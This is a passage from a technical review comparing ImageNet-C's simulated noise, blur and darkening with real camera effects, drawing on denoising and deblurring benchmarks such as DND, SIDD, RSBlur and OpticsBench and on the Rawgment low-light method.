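The calculation is only approximate because the curve bends. In the dark patch, a typical downward error becomes 0.030 in sRGB and a typical upward one 0.027, so the noise is slightly lopsided. The approximation fails close to black, where the noise is as large as the signal. A camera's own tone curve usually brightens shadows further, which would widen the difference between the patches.

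ImageNet-C's shot noise is less realistic than its Gaussian noise in how its strength varies with brightness. The Poisson law holds for the raw image, but ImageNet-C applies it to sRGB values, which makes bright areas much noisier than dark ones. In the example's finished photograph, dark areas are noisier than bright ones. Gaussian noise has the same strength everywhere, which is also wrong but closer to the camera's pattern. At severity 1, the Gaussian noise is also about three to four times as strong as the camera's noise.

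A program can reproduce how camera noise varies with brightness. Cheng and colleagues convert a finished picture to linear values with the inverse of the sRGB curve, add Gaussian noise whose variance follows the raw formula, and apply the curve again. But the added noise is still independent from pixel to pixel, unlike the noise in most finished photographs.

### How grain turns into blotches

Demosaicing creates much of the correlation between noise in neighbouring pixels. In a Bayer mosaic, a simple interpolation fills in the missing green value at a red pixel with the average of its four green neighbours. If each measured value has independent noise of size *σ*, averaging four of them halves the noise to *σ*/2. The interpolated value has a correlation of 0.5 with each neighbour because it contains a quarter of that neighbour's error. Red readings are scarcer, so the program often averages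 only two, which gives noise of 0.71*σ* and a correlation of 0.71 with each reading. The independent noise in ImageNet-C has zero correlation between pixels at any distance.

Colour correction then mixes noise between the channels. Suppose the ISP computes the corrected red as 1.6 times the measured red, minus 0.4 times the green, minus 0.2 times the blue. A grey patch keeps its value because 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 1. But if the errors in the three channels are independent and equally large, the typical error in red grows to 1.66 times its original size. A green reading that is too high also makes the corrected red too low.

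Denoising removes most of the fine grain and leaves smoother noise behind. A denoiser that averaged 5 by 5 pixels would cut the standard deviation of independent noise to a fifth, but the windows for two adjacent pixels share 20 of their 25 readings, so the remaining noise would have a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours. Real denoisers avoid averaging across edges, but they also have difficulty removing slow variation, because a faint patch of noise several pixels wide looks like ordinary shading.

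JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each as a mixture of patterns, from flat to finely chequered. It discards weak fine patterns, so mild grain disappears, while stronger grain survives as a few isolated ripples. Most encoders also store colour at half resolution, which spreads colour errors over neighbouring pixels. Cheng and colleagues point out that a compressor can't distinguish noise from detail. It therefore uses part of the file to store noise and loses some useful detail.

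Shrinking matters even more for a classifier. When software shrinks a phone picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 224, it averages about 324 original pixels into each new one. Only about 81 of those have a measured red value and 162 a measured green value, so independent noise falls by a factor of about 9 in red and 13 in green. The dark patch's noise of 0.028 drops to roughly 0.003 in red and 0.002 in green, below the 0.004 step between neighbouring levels in an ordinary picture file.

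For a shrunken photo to have as much noise as ImageNet-C's mildest setting, the noise in the original's red channel would need a standard deviation of about 0.72. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel could not produce this, because values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. The classifier would see far more noise if it received a small crop of the photo, such as a distant pedestrian, or if the software shrank the photo by skipping pixels instead of averaging them.

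A measurement by Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, agrees with this estimate. They estimated the noise in pictures from a two-megapixel camera on a small autonomous vehicle. After the camera's processing and some downsizing, the noise had a standard deviation of less than half of one brightness level, so they left it out of their standard simulation.

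### Denoisers on real photographs

For many years, researchers tested denoisers by adding independent Gaussian noise to good photographs. Whether the resulting rankings held for real noise was unclear, because nobody has the noise-free version of a noisy photograph. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (Plötz and Roth, 2017) introduced a benchmark for this, the Darmstadt Noise Dataset (DND). It contains 50 scenes from four cameras, with sensors ranging from a phone's to a full-frame camera's. Plötz and Roth photographed each scene at a high ISO and again at the camera's lowest ISO. They lengthened the second exposure in proportion to the drop in ISO, so the second picture was as bright as the first but had hardly any noise.

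The two pictures still didn't match exactly, even with the camera on a weighted tripod and triggered by an app over WiFi. Clouds moved, lamps flickered, the camera shifted by a fraction of a pixel, and its gain and exposure time weren't quite what it reported. Plötz and Roth marked moving objects by hand and excluded them, corrected brightness and alignment, then removed gradual differences in illumination with a smoothing filter. In simulated pairs, the corrected reference had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 53.7 decibels when compared with the true clean picture, well above what any denoiser achieved. Each extra 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error.

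RENOIR, an earlier set of real pairs, was made without such care. According to *Natural Image Noise Dataset* (2019), the light sometimes differs between RENOIR's pictures of the same scene, and some are badly overexposed. But Plötz and Roth's smoothing lets some of the slowly varying part of the noise leak into the reference, so a denoiser's score on DND is probably a poor measure of how well it removes broad bands or clouds of noise.

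The raw images had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 39.4 decibels, equivalent to noise with a standard deviation of 2.74 on a scale from 0 to 255. Denoising papers usually added noise with a standard deviation of at least 10, which Plötz and Roth call "mostly a historical artefact". Such papers often work on finished pictures, though, so comparing them with raw images is a little unfair. When Plötz and Roth converted their photographs to sRGB with a simple pipeline that didn't denoise, the average was 30.0 decibels, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 8. That is much closer to 10, but it is only 40 per cent of ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise, which is about 20 on this scale, and a twelfth of its strongest.

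Plötz and Roth ran eight denoisers on 1,000 crops. BM3D, a method from the mid-2000s that filters similar patches of an image together, did best on raw images, at 46.6 decibels. TNRD, a newer network trained on Gaussian noise, got 45.0. Another network, MLP, got 42.7, and a method called NCSR got about the same. In earlier tests on Gaussian noise, both TNRD and NCSR had seemed better than BM3D.

Part of the reason was that raw noise varies with brightness. When Plötz and Roth first transformed the readings so that noise was equally strong everywhere, NCSR rose by 4.2 decibels to 47.1 and nearly tied with BM3D. The two networks remained about 1.4 decibels behind. MLP may have lagged because the available versions were trained to remove stronger noise, of 10 or more on the 255-point scale. That doesn't explain TNRD's gap, since Plötz and Roth trained ten versions of it to cover the range of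 noise in their photographs. They suspect that the networks generalise poorly to kinds of noise absent from their training.

The sRGB results were worse still. TNRD's output scored 29.92 decibels, below the 29.98 of the unprocessed noisy images. BM3D scored 34.6 when it denoised sRGB images and 37.9 when it denoised the raw images before conversion. Plötz and Roth attribute the difference to correlations between pixels and colours in sRGB. Their measurements support this, because the noise in the raw images was almost independent, with an average correlation between pixels of 0.017.

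Later datasets followed the same approach. *Real-world Noisy Image Denoising* (2018) covers 40 scenes and five cameras. SIDD, which Abdelhamed, Lin and Brown released in 2018, focuses on phones. Its raw portion has 320 pairs of noisy and clean images from five phone models at three lighting levels.

### Simulating noise before the ISP

Zou and Fu used SIDD to compare the histograms of real and simulated noise by KL divergence. Averaged across the five phones, the divergence was 0.754 for Gaussian noise of constant strength and 0.047 for noise that follows the raw formula, with Poisson shot noise and Gaussian read noise. So just letting the noise grow with brightness removes about 94 per cent of the divergence.

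Zou and Fu trained the same network on different kinds of noise and tested it on real photographs from the Samsung Galaxy S6. Training on constant Gaussian noise gave 47.6 decibels and training on Poisson-Gaussian noise gave 49.9, a 42 per cent lower squared error. Training on real pairs of noisy and clean pictures gave 50.1. Their simulation, which adds row noise and colour bias and estimates all its settings from the noisy test images, also reached 50.1. When they replaced it with plain Gaussian noise whose variance depends on brightness, they lost only 0.09 decibels, so the extra sensor details made hardly any difference on this phone.

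Simulated noise with a histogram closer to that of real noise didn't always train a better denoiser. Noise Flow, a neural network that learns to generate noise from real examples, had a KL divergence of 0.062 on the Galaxy S6, against 0.479 for constant Gaussian noise. But the denoiser trained on Noise Flow's output reached 45.0 decibels, 2.6 lower than the one trained on Gaussian noise. Zou and Fu explain that statistical models can produce noise for every ISO setting in a continuous range, which gives a denoiser more varied training data. The generated noise may also have had flaws that don't show up in a histogram, such as wrong correlations between pixels.

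Zhang and colleagues took much of the simulation out of the process. They recorded ten frames in a dark room for each ISO setting, which captured whatever noise the electronics produced without any need to model it. To make a noisy training image, they replaced the light in a clean raw image with Poisson-distributed photon counts and added a patch from a dark frame. Three phones in SIDD gave these results in decibels:

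| Noise in the training images | Galaxy S6 | iPhone 7 | Google Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson-Gaussian, settings from the camera's files | 34.6 | 44.6 | 36.7 |
| Noise Flow | 44.7 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| Poisson-Gaussian, settings measured by Zhang and colleagues | 45.4 | 56.7 | 46.5 |
| Poisson draws plus real dark frames | 45.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Real pairs | 44.4 | 55.6 | 44.6 |

The largest difference in the table comes from the two numbers *s* and *r*. Earlier researchers had relied on the estimates that cameras store in their raw files. Zhang and colleagues measured the values themselves and gained about 10 to 12 decibels with the same formula. Their result also overturned an earlier conclusion that neural noise generators beat the physical model, because that comparison had used the faulty settings. Anyone simulating noise therefore has good reason to check its strength before adding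 more physics to the model.

Simulated noise may have beaten real pairs because real pairs are limited in number and each contains one fixed sample of noise, while a program can add fresh noise to a clean image every time the network trains on it. The figures can't be compared with Zou and Fu's because the two teams trained and tested on different selections of images.

The finer details of sensor noise begin to matter in near darkness. Zhang and colleagues also tested on ELD, a set of raw images taken with larger cameras at exposures up to 200 times too short. At normal exposure on a Sony A7S2, all the physical simulations scored between 53.4 and 53.9 decibels. At a hundredth of the normal exposure, the plain Poisson-Gaussian model scored 47.0, and a model with row noise and adjustable tails scored 47.8.

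Dark frames at that exposure did well only when Zhang and colleagues preserved their structure. Picking individual pixels at random destroyed the row pattern and gave 45.7 decibels, while picking whole patches aligned with the colour mosaic gave 47.1. They then undid the sensor's rounding by replacing each reading with a random value from a smooth curve fitted to the noise, which raised the result to 47.9. These refinements are probably unnecessary for benchmarks that represent ordinary photographs.

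More recent simulations combine noise with other damage. In *Toward Efficient Deep Blind RAW Image Restoration*, Conde, Vasluianu and Timofte (2024) add noise, blur, underexposure and coarser rounding to raw phone images. They draw the noise settings from several real sensors and vary the point at which the noise is added. Their restoration network raised the PSNR of degraded test images from 35.4 to 38.9 decibels, but the same program degraded those images, so the score measures how well the network undoes the simulation. For real photographs they show visual examples, which are weaker evidence than the measurements on DND and SIDD.

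### What this means for recognition

PSNR is a poor guide to how well classifiers handle degraded images, so a noise simulation that improves a denoiser's PSNR by two decibels might change a classifier's accuracy a lot or not at all. DND and SIDD provide a clean reference for every image but no object labels for testing a classifier.

Elmquist and colleagues measured how noise affects a recognition program. They trained and tested a traffic-cone detector on real and simulated pictures to see which parts of a camera simulation mattered. Changes in colour, scene and location had far more influence than local image effects. However, the only noise they tried was constant Gaussian noise of 0.01, an eighth of ImageNet-C's mildest setting, and their real pictures had almost no noise to compare it with. The study therefore suggests that noise is unimportant for a camera in a well-lit room, but it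 doesn't show whether Gaussian noise is a good substitute for heavy real noise.

Miller and colleagues found that clean accuracy predicts models' results far better under correlated noise than under independent noise. This is another indirect clue that ImageNet-C's independent noise probably ranks classifiers differently from the blotchy noise of a finished photograph. But their correlated noise copied the correlations of ordinary picture content, which differ from those of camera noise.

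A direct test would need labelled objects photographed at both low and high ISO, as in DND. Researchers could make two simulated sets from the low-ISO pictures, one by adding Gaussian noise matched in strength to the high-ISO pictures, and the other by adding noise to the raw versions. A simulation would have predictive fidelity if classifiers lost similar accuracy on it and on the high-ISO pictures, and ranked in the same order on both. Experiments that rephotograph displayed ImageNet pictures at high ISO come fairly close to this design, as do those that add noise to raw images before training a low-light detector, but both change more than the noise.

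## How does simulated blur differ from real blur?

Blur spreads the light from each point in the scene over many pixels, whereas noise disturbs the reading of each pixel. Engineers can study blur almost as directly as noise, because a rig with two sensors behind one lens can record a blurred and a sharp image of the same moment. They have mostly used such rigs to improve deblurring software. Most of the evidence on classifiers comes from comparing one kind of simulated blur with another.

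### The blur in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C has four blur functions, and each applies one operation to the whole finished picture. Its defocus blur uses a disk with the same radius for every object and colour channel.

The motion function averages pixels along a straight line. In YAMLE's rewritten version, the line is 21 pixels long at severity 1 and 41 at severity 5. The weights follow a bell curve, so the streak fades towards both ends, whereas an object moving at a steady speed leaves an even streak. The direction is random within a 90-degree range, which leaves out half of all possible directions.

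Zoom blur at severity 5 overlays copies of the picture enlarged in steps of 3 per cent, so a point near the edge of a 224-pixel picture shifts by more than 3 pixels from one copy to the next. A thin pole there becomes a row of faint poles instead of a continuous smear. A camera moving forward would also enlarge near things faster than distant ones, but the function enlarges everything equally.

Real frosted glass scatters the light from each point of an object over a patch that grows with the object's distance from the glass, so a hand pressed against a shower door looks almost sharp. The glass blur function instead swaps pixels over the same short distances across the whole image.

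### Blur from the lens

A lens focused at distance *S* spreads the light from a point at distance *d* over a disk on the sensor. For a simple lens with focal length *f* and an aperture of diameter *A*, the disk's diameter is

$$b = A\,\frac{f}{S-f}\,\frac{|d-S|}{d}$$

ImageNet-C applies the same defocus blur to the whole image, whereas a real lens blurs objects by different amounts depending on their distance. Suppose a full-frame camera with a 50 mm lens at f/1.8 focuses on a cup one metre away. In a copy of the photo shrunk to 224 pixels wide, the cup is sharp, a vase 20 cm behind it has a blur disk 1.5 pixels across, and the distant background has one 9 pixels across.

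A phone with a 4 mm lens at f/1.8, focused on the same cup, blurs the distant background by only 0.4 pixels. To match the blur at severity 5, the phone would have to focus about 2.4 cm from its lens.

Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) point out in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* that blur hardly changes with depth beyond a certain distance, which is several metres for a car's camera. Some later benchmarks estimate each pixel's depth and vary the blur accordingly.

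Lenses also blur things that are in focus. A real lens never brings all the light from a point back together, and these errors, called aberrations, give the resulting spot a characteristic shape. Coma draws it out like a comet's tail, astigmatism stretches it along one direction, and trefoil gives it three points. Chromatic aberration makes the spot differ between red, green and blue, which leaves coloured fringes along the edges of objects. The spot's shape usually also changes from the centre of the picture to its borders. Müller and colleagues are particularly concerned with cars, because makers under cost pressure may accept poorer lenses and heat can deform a lens in use.

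### Blur from movement

A shaking hand moves the camera along a curved path, so a small lamp appears in the photo as a curved streak rather than a straight line. The streak is brighter where the hand paused because the sensor collected more light there. If the camera also rotates, streaks in the corners of the image differ from those in the middle.

When the subject moves and the camera is still, only the subject blurs. In a photo of a cyclist passing a wall, the bicycle leaves a streak while the wall stays sharp, whereas a program that smears the whole picture blurs both. Near the bicycle's edges, the sensor records the wall for part of the exposure and the bicycle for the rest, so the outline looks partly transparent.

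Simulated blur also smooths away the noise that a real blurred photograph would keep. ImageNet-C's mildest defocus blur averages over a disk of 29 pixels, which reduces noise that is independent between pixels to less than a fifth of its original strength.

### Bright lights in a blurred picture

Real blur mixes light, but ImageNet-C mixes sRGB values. The difference is largest where a bright spot passes over a dark area.

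If a white highlight with an sRGB value of 1 covers a dark pixel with a value of 0.10 for a tenth of the exposure, averaging the sRGB values gives 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. A sensor averages light instead. An sRGB value of 0.10 corresponds to 1 per cent of full brightness, so the pixel collects 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109 of the light needed for white, which is an sRGB value of about 0.36.

A lamp is often brighter than the brightest value a sensor can record. If the lamp is five times as bright as white, and blur mixes 10% lamp with 90% dark background (0.01) at a pixel, that pixel collects 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.509 in linear light, or about 0.74 in sRGB.

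| How the pixel's value comes about | sRGB value | Level out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the sRGB values | 0.19 | 48 |
| Average of the light, then the sRGB curve | 0.36 | 93 |
| The same, with a highlight five times as bright as white | 0.74 | 189 |

A program that blurs a finished photograph can average the light correctly by undoing the sRGB curve first. It can't reliably reproduce the trails left by bright lamps, because a lamp appears as plain white in the photograph and its true brightness is lost. As a result, light trails that are crisp and bright in real night pictures become dim smudges in simulated ones.

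The opposite happens with dark objects, which real blur can erase but simulated blur can leave visible. If a dark twig covers the same very bright lamp for a tenth of the exposure, the sensor still collects 4.5 times the light needed for white, so the twig disappears. Averaging sRGB values would leave a faint grey mark with a value of 0.91, where white is 1.

Blurring sRGB values instead of linear light causes little error where neighbouring tones are similar. An equal mix of sRGB values 0.4 and 0.6 comes out as 0.50 when averaged in sRGB and 0.51 when averaged in linear light. Blurring in sRGB is therefore reasonable for a cloudy landscape but a poor approximation for a street at night.

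### Recording real and simulated blur together

Rim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring*, tested which of these differences matter for deblurring software. They built a camera in which a beam splitter divides the light from one lens between two synchronised sensors. One sensor took a single blurred picture with a 0.1-second exposure while the other took nine sharp pictures with exposures of 0.005 seconds each. A filter in front of the first sensor let through 5 per cent of the light to offset its 20 times longer exposure.

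Rim and colleagues held the rig by hand so that their shaking would blur the pictures. Their dataset, RSBlur, contains 13,358 blurred pictures of 697 outdoor scenes. They saved the pictures as raw images and corrected small differences in position and colour between the sensors. They then processed them with a simple ISP that applied white balance, demosaicing, colour correction and the sRGB curve. It didn't denoise or sharpen, so its output is simpler than a phone's.

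Because every blurred picture has nine sharp ones from the same moment, averaging the sharp ones gives a simulated version of the same blur. Rim and colleagues improved this simulation step by step. For each version, they trained the same deblurring network, SRN-DeblurNet, and tested it on 3,360 real blurred pictures from scenes it hadn't seen. The steps were as follows:

- Averaging the sRGB values of the nine frames, which is the crudest method.
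- Undoing the sRGB curve first, so that the program averages light.
- Using a neural network to fill the gaps between frames, which raises their number from nine to 65. The nine exposures cover only 0.045 of the 0.1 seconds, so without this step a moving lamp leaves separate dots.
- Adding Gaussian noise to the finished picture. Its standard deviation averaged 0.011, about a seventh of ImageNet-C's mildest setting.
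- Restoring clipped highlights. The program finds pixels that were fully white in the sharp frames, adds a random amount of extra light along their path, and clips the result.
- Replacing the Gaussian noise with shot and read noise in the raw image, at strengths measured from the camera, and then running the ISP.

The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios of the deblurred pictures, in decibels. Rim and colleagues also scored pictures with clipped highlights separately from those without.

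| Training images | All test pictures | With clipped highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| sRGB values averaged | 30.12 | 28.67 | 31.47 |
| Light averaged | 30.90 | 29.60 | 32.13 |
| + frames filled in | 30.20 | 29.06 | 31.27 |
| + Gaussian noise | 31.77 | 30.28 | 33.17 |
| + clipped highlights | 31.83 | 30.47 | 33.12 |
| + raw noise and ISP | 32.06 | 30.74 | 33.30 |
| Real blurred pictures | 32.53 | 31.20 | 33.78 |

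Interpolating extra frames made the training images look smoother but lowered the score by 0.70 decibels. Rim and colleagues explain that averaging more frames removes more noise, while the test images are noisy. When they added noise to both versions, the interpolated one scored slightly higher, at 31.77 decibels against 31.69. Adding noise gave the largest single gain, 1.57 decibels, although noise isn't part of the blur. The blur in ImageNet-C also removes noise, so its smoothness may be as unrealistic as its shape.

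Simulating highlights helped only with pictures that contained them. Rim and colleagues also copied the highlight pixels from the real blurred photographs, which a normal simulation could not do. With raw noise and the ISP, this method scored 32.06, the same as the random method, so a crude guess at the lamp's brightness was good enough here.

The full simulation closed four fifths of the gap between the crudest method and real training pictures. The remaining gap of 0.47 decibels is about 11 per cent more squared error. This remaining gap was almost the same for pictures with and without clipped highlights, so missing highlights probably don't explain it. Rim and colleagues say their simple ISP and highlight method may be weaknesses, and that there may be other causes.

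The importance of each step also depends on the network. In a partial repeat of the experiment with another network, MIMO-UNet, Gaussian noise added only 0.80 decibels, while raw noise and the ISP added 2.24. The full simulation again came close to real pictures, at 32.08 decibels against 32.73.

Comparing the simulated pictures with the real ones pixel by pixel would have led to choosing the wrong simulation. The version with filled-in frames, highlights and no noise was closest to the real pictures, at 36.0 decibels, compared with 33.2 for the full simulation. Random noise in one picture never matches random noise in another, so adding it increases the pixel differences even when it has the right strength. The KL divergence between the noise histograms was lower, and so better, for the full simulation (0.33) than for the version with Gaussian noise and highlights (0.43).

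### Other cameras and blur in the raw image

Rim and colleagues then applied their method to GoPro, a widely used set of sharp video frames, and tested the trained networks on real blur from two other collections. RealBlur was shot with a Sony camera and BSD with a machine-vision camera. On RealBlur, plain averaging of light gave a score of 28.9 decibels. Imitating the Sony's noise, colours and tone curve raised it to 30.3, and training on RealBlur's real pictures gave 30.8.

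On BSD, the same Sony settings lowered the score from 31.4 to 30.5, because BSD's camera processes its pictures differently. A network trained on BSD's real pictures scored 28.7 on RealBlur, lower than one trained on the simulation with Sony settings, and a network trained on RealBlur's real pictures scored 29.7 on BSD. A simulation that imitates the right camera can therefore be more useful for training than real photographs from another camera. The settings needn't be exact, since using estimates from files on the internet lowered the score on RealBlur by only 0.1 decibels.

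They also tried an approach closer to ImageNet-C, blurring each whole picture with one random shake pattern instead of averaging video frames. Training on these pictures, with the Sony's noise and ISP and restored highlights, scored 30.75 on RealBlur, 0.04 below training on real pictures. On BSD, however, blurring the whole picture and adding Gaussian noise and highlights scored 30.3, against 31.4 for averaged frames. One blur pattern for the whole picture may be enough when only the camera moves, but may be less suitable when objects in the scene move separately.

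Wei, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Blur Synthesis for Deep Real-World Image Deblurring*, moved the averaging to the raw image. They argue that a simulation should average frames before ISP processing because a real sensor adds up light before the ISP changes it. They interpolated frames between GoPro's video frames and converted them to raw images with CycleISP, a neural network that imitates camera processing in both directions. They then averaged a random number of these raw images and used CycleISP again to turn the result into a finished picture.

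Wei and colleagues trained four deblurring networks on blur made by averaging raw images, and again on blur made by averaging finished pictures of similar content, then tested them on BSD. Averaging raw images raised the networks' average scores by 0.23, 0.63, 0.88 and 0.99 decibels. MIMO-UNet, which gained the least, scored 0.46 decibels lower with raw averaging on the pictures with the shortest exposures.

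Most of this gain may come from averaging light, not from the raw format. Rim and colleagues note that averaging raw images gives the same result as averaging linear sRGB images, because the conversion between them is linear. In their experiment, averaging light gained 0.78 decibels over averaging sRGB values, which is within Wei and colleagues' range. Wei and colleagues did not add noise or restore highlights, and their deblurring network still failed on night pictures with saturated areas.

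### Classifiers and blur

The experiments with deblurring networks measure how useful simulated blur is for training, but they don't show whether a classifier reacts the same way to simulated and real blur.

Before ImageNet-C existed, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (*Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, 2016) studied how blur affects classifiers. They resized each ImageNet validation image to 384 pixels on its shorter side and blurred it with disks, straight streaks or curved shake patterns whose brightness varied along the path. They tested VGG-16, a network trained on mostly sharp images, and counted an answer as correct if the right category was among its five best guesses. A disk with a radius of 8 pixels lowered accuracy from 90.9 to 61.0 per cent.

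They also trained the network for three more rounds on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures:

| Blur in the test | Original network | Trained with disks of four sizes | Trained with camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| Disk, radius 8 | 61.0 | 87.0 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal streak, 8 pixels | 83.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 |

Training on disk blur helped the network handle camera shake but made it slightly worse on straight streaks, while training on shake helped with every kind of blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich later cited this work as evidence that training on one type of blur isn't enough to generalise to others, but the table suggests the choice of type matters a lot. Shake patterns point in many directions, which may be why training on them helps with more kinds of blur than training on round disks does.

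The size of the network's input also changed the effect of blur. With the 8-pixel disk, VGG-16 scored 61.0 per cent when the software shrank the blurred pictures to 256 pixels and 22.5 per cent when it enlarged them to 512. A severity level is therefore hard to interpret without the input size. Vasiljevic and colleagues point out that all the blur was simulated and uniform across the picture.

Müller and colleagues tested whether ImageNet-C's disk can stand in for other lens errors. They described each error by how far it bends the light wave leaving the lens out of its ideal shape. If *W* is this deviation at each point *(x, y)* of the lens opening *P*, and *λ* is the wavelength, the lens turns a point of light into the pattern

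$$h_\lambda = \left|\,\mathcal{F}\!\left\{P(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i\,W_\lambda(x,y)/\lambda}\right\}\right|^2$$

where *F* is the Fourier transform, which here calculates how the waves from all parts of the opening add up on the sensor. They built *W* from Zernike polynomials, a standard set of shapes that opticians also use to describe errors of the human eye. The resulting benchmark, OpticsBench, has four corruptions: astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and defocus mixed with spherical aberration, in which the outer part of the lens focuses at a different distance from the middle. Each has five severities and a separate pattern for every colour channel.

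To keep the comparison fair, Müller and colleagues adjusted each pattern until its effect on sharpness matched that of ImageNet-C's disk at the same severity. They then tested 70 networks on ImageNet pictures and ranked them by accuracy under each kind of blur. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.276 between the disk and the lens errors. Ignoring ties, the disk and a lens error put a pair of networks in the same order about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

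That is low, especially since differences in clean accuracy would normally raise such figures. Networks trained on heavily altered images kept their advantage more reliably, and vision transformers, which also train on varied images, were always among the top five.

Part of the disagreement may come from imperfect matching, since patterns of supposedly equal strength were not equally difficult. On a 100-category version of the test, a DenseNet at severity 5 scored 14.5 per cent with the disk, 12.3 with astigmatism and 20.9 with trefoil.

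The shape of the blur also mattered in training. Müller and colleagues trained the DenseNet on images with lens errors but not disk blur. At severity 3, accuracy rose by 28 to 30 points on the lens errors and by 18 points on the disk blur. Accuracy also rose on damage unrelated to lenses, such as Gaussian noise at severity 2, where it went from 34.5 to 47.5 per cent.

OpticsBench is more varied than ImageNet-C's defocus but still simplifies real blur. It applies one pattern to each finished picture, and the pattern doesn't change across the frame or with distance. Each pattern also isolates one Zernike shape, whereas real lenses mix several errors. Müller and colleagues say that blur in real photographs would usually be smaller than their patterns, except on small objects such as distant pedestrians. Their results show that the disk is a poor substitute for other simulated lens errors, but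 do not show that OpticsBench predicts accuracy on photographs taken through a bad lens.

In tests on driving images, lens errors don't consistently make object detection worse. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which a simulated three-element lens lowered a detector's average precision from 61 per cent to between 54 and 55. Simpler approximations of the lens gave nearly the same result. In another study it describes, six detectors mostly did better on images with a mild simulated lens error than on the originals.

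Colour fringes, or chromatic aberration, may matter least. The survey rates a study of simulated chromatic aberration as neutral for detection, and *Towards Blind Lens Aberration Correction via Large LensLib Pre-training and Discrete Degradation* (2025) found that chromatic aberration made little difference to networks that correct lens errors. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks (2021) collected 1,000 photographs with real blur from 100 ImageNet categories as a counterpart to ImageNet-C's simulated blur.

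## Can a darkened image stand in for a low-light photograph?

ImageNet-C's brightness corruption only lightens images, and none of its other 14 corruptions simulates darkness. Results under the brightness corruption are also only weakly related to accuracy on night-time driving scenes. A researcher could simulate night photographs for testing classifiers by multiplying all pixel values by 0.3, but photographs taken in low light differ from bright ones in more than brightness.

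### What changes when light is scarce

If a pixel collects *N* photons on average, its shot noise is √*N*, so its signal-to-noise ratio is also √*N*. A pixel that collects 1,000 photons is typically off by about 32, or 3 per cent, while one that collects 10 is typically off by about 3, or 32 per cent. Dividing the brighter pixel's reading by 100 also gives 10, but it reduces the error to about 0.3, so the darkened image has about a tenth of the shot noise of a real photograph taken in that little light.

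| | Signal in photons | Shot noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | The same with read noise of 3 photons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright photograph | 1,000 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| Photograph with 1 per cent of the light | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Bright photograph divided by 100 | 10 | 0.32 | 32 | 31 |

*Photon Limited Object Detection Using Non Local Feature Matching and Knowledge Distillation* (2021) points out that this randomness would remain even if the sensor had no read noise. A camera with automatic exposure usually raises the gain in the dark, which also amplifies the noise, so many night photographs are grainy rather than dark. The camera can also lengthen the exposure, but Lu and Jung note that hand shake limits how long a phone's exposure can be before the picture blurs.

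Night also changes the scene itself. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) mention artificial lights as an example in *Similarity Min-Max*. Darkening a photograph of a street at noon leaves the sun's shadows in place and the street lamps off.

Lamps also change the colour of what they light. Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, rendered three-dimensional models of objects under lights of different strengths and colours, from orange (1,900 kelvin) to blue (20,000 kelvin). A ResNet-18 trained on normal light quickly lost accuracy as the light became less like that in its training images.

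### How Rawgment darkens a picture

Multiplying sRGB values doesn't even reproduce the brightness of a darker scene. Halving a light tone of 0.8 leaves 22 per cent of the original light, while halving a shadow of 0.1 leaves 39 per cent. Dimming the scene would reduce both by the same proportion. *Rawgment* (Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues, 2022) therefore changes the brightness in the raw image, before the ISP applies its tone curve. The method was developed for augmentation, which means randomly altering training pictures so that a network learns to cope with variety.

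Their noise model is close to the raw formula for shot and read noise, but it splits read noise into a part that arises before the gain, *σ_d*, and a part that arises after it, *σ_r*. To measure both, they photographed a colour chart 100 times in a row at several gains. The method then works as follows:

1. The program picks a factor *p_u* for the amount of light and a factor *p_g* for the gain.
2. It multiplies every raw reading *x* by *p_u p_g*. This shrinks or enlarges the noise already in the picture along with the signal.
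3. It calculates how much noise a real photograph with that light and gain would contain, subtracts the noise that is already there, and adds the difference as random Gaussian noise.
4. It runs the ISP on the result.

Let *V*(*x*, *g*) be the variance of the noise in a raw reading *x* at gain *g*. If *α* is the share of photons that the sensor records, the model gives

$$V(x, g) = \sigma_r^2 + g^2\sigma_d^2 + \alpha g x$$

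The noise that the program adds in the third step then has the variance

$$\sigma_{\text{add}}^2 = V(p_u p_g x,\; p_g g) - (p_u p_g)^2\, V(x, g)$$

The first term is the noise variance that a real photograph would have, and the second is the variance left after scaling. Suppose *g* and *α* are both 1, there is no read noise, and the program reduces 1,000 photons to 10 without changing the gain. The first term is then 10 and the second is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, so the program adds noise with a variance of 9.9. The total variance is 10, the same as for a pixel that collects 10 photons.

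Earlier methods treated the bright picture as free of noise and added the full amount expected in the dark one. This hardly matters when the program removes 99 per cent of the light, because the variance comes to 10.1 instead of 10. When the program only halves the light, however, the variance should be 500 and the darkened picture already has 250, so adding another 500 makes the noise 22 per cent too strong. In their photographs of the colour chart, Yoshimura and colleagues also found that the existing noise was negligible under strong darkening but caused a visible mismatch under mild darkening.

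Rawgment can also change the colour of the light by using different factors for the red, green and blue pixels. It treats blur in a similar way, adding back the noise that averaging neighbouring pixels removes. It can't properly turn a dark picture into a bright one, because the added noise would need a negative variance.

### What Rawgment achieved

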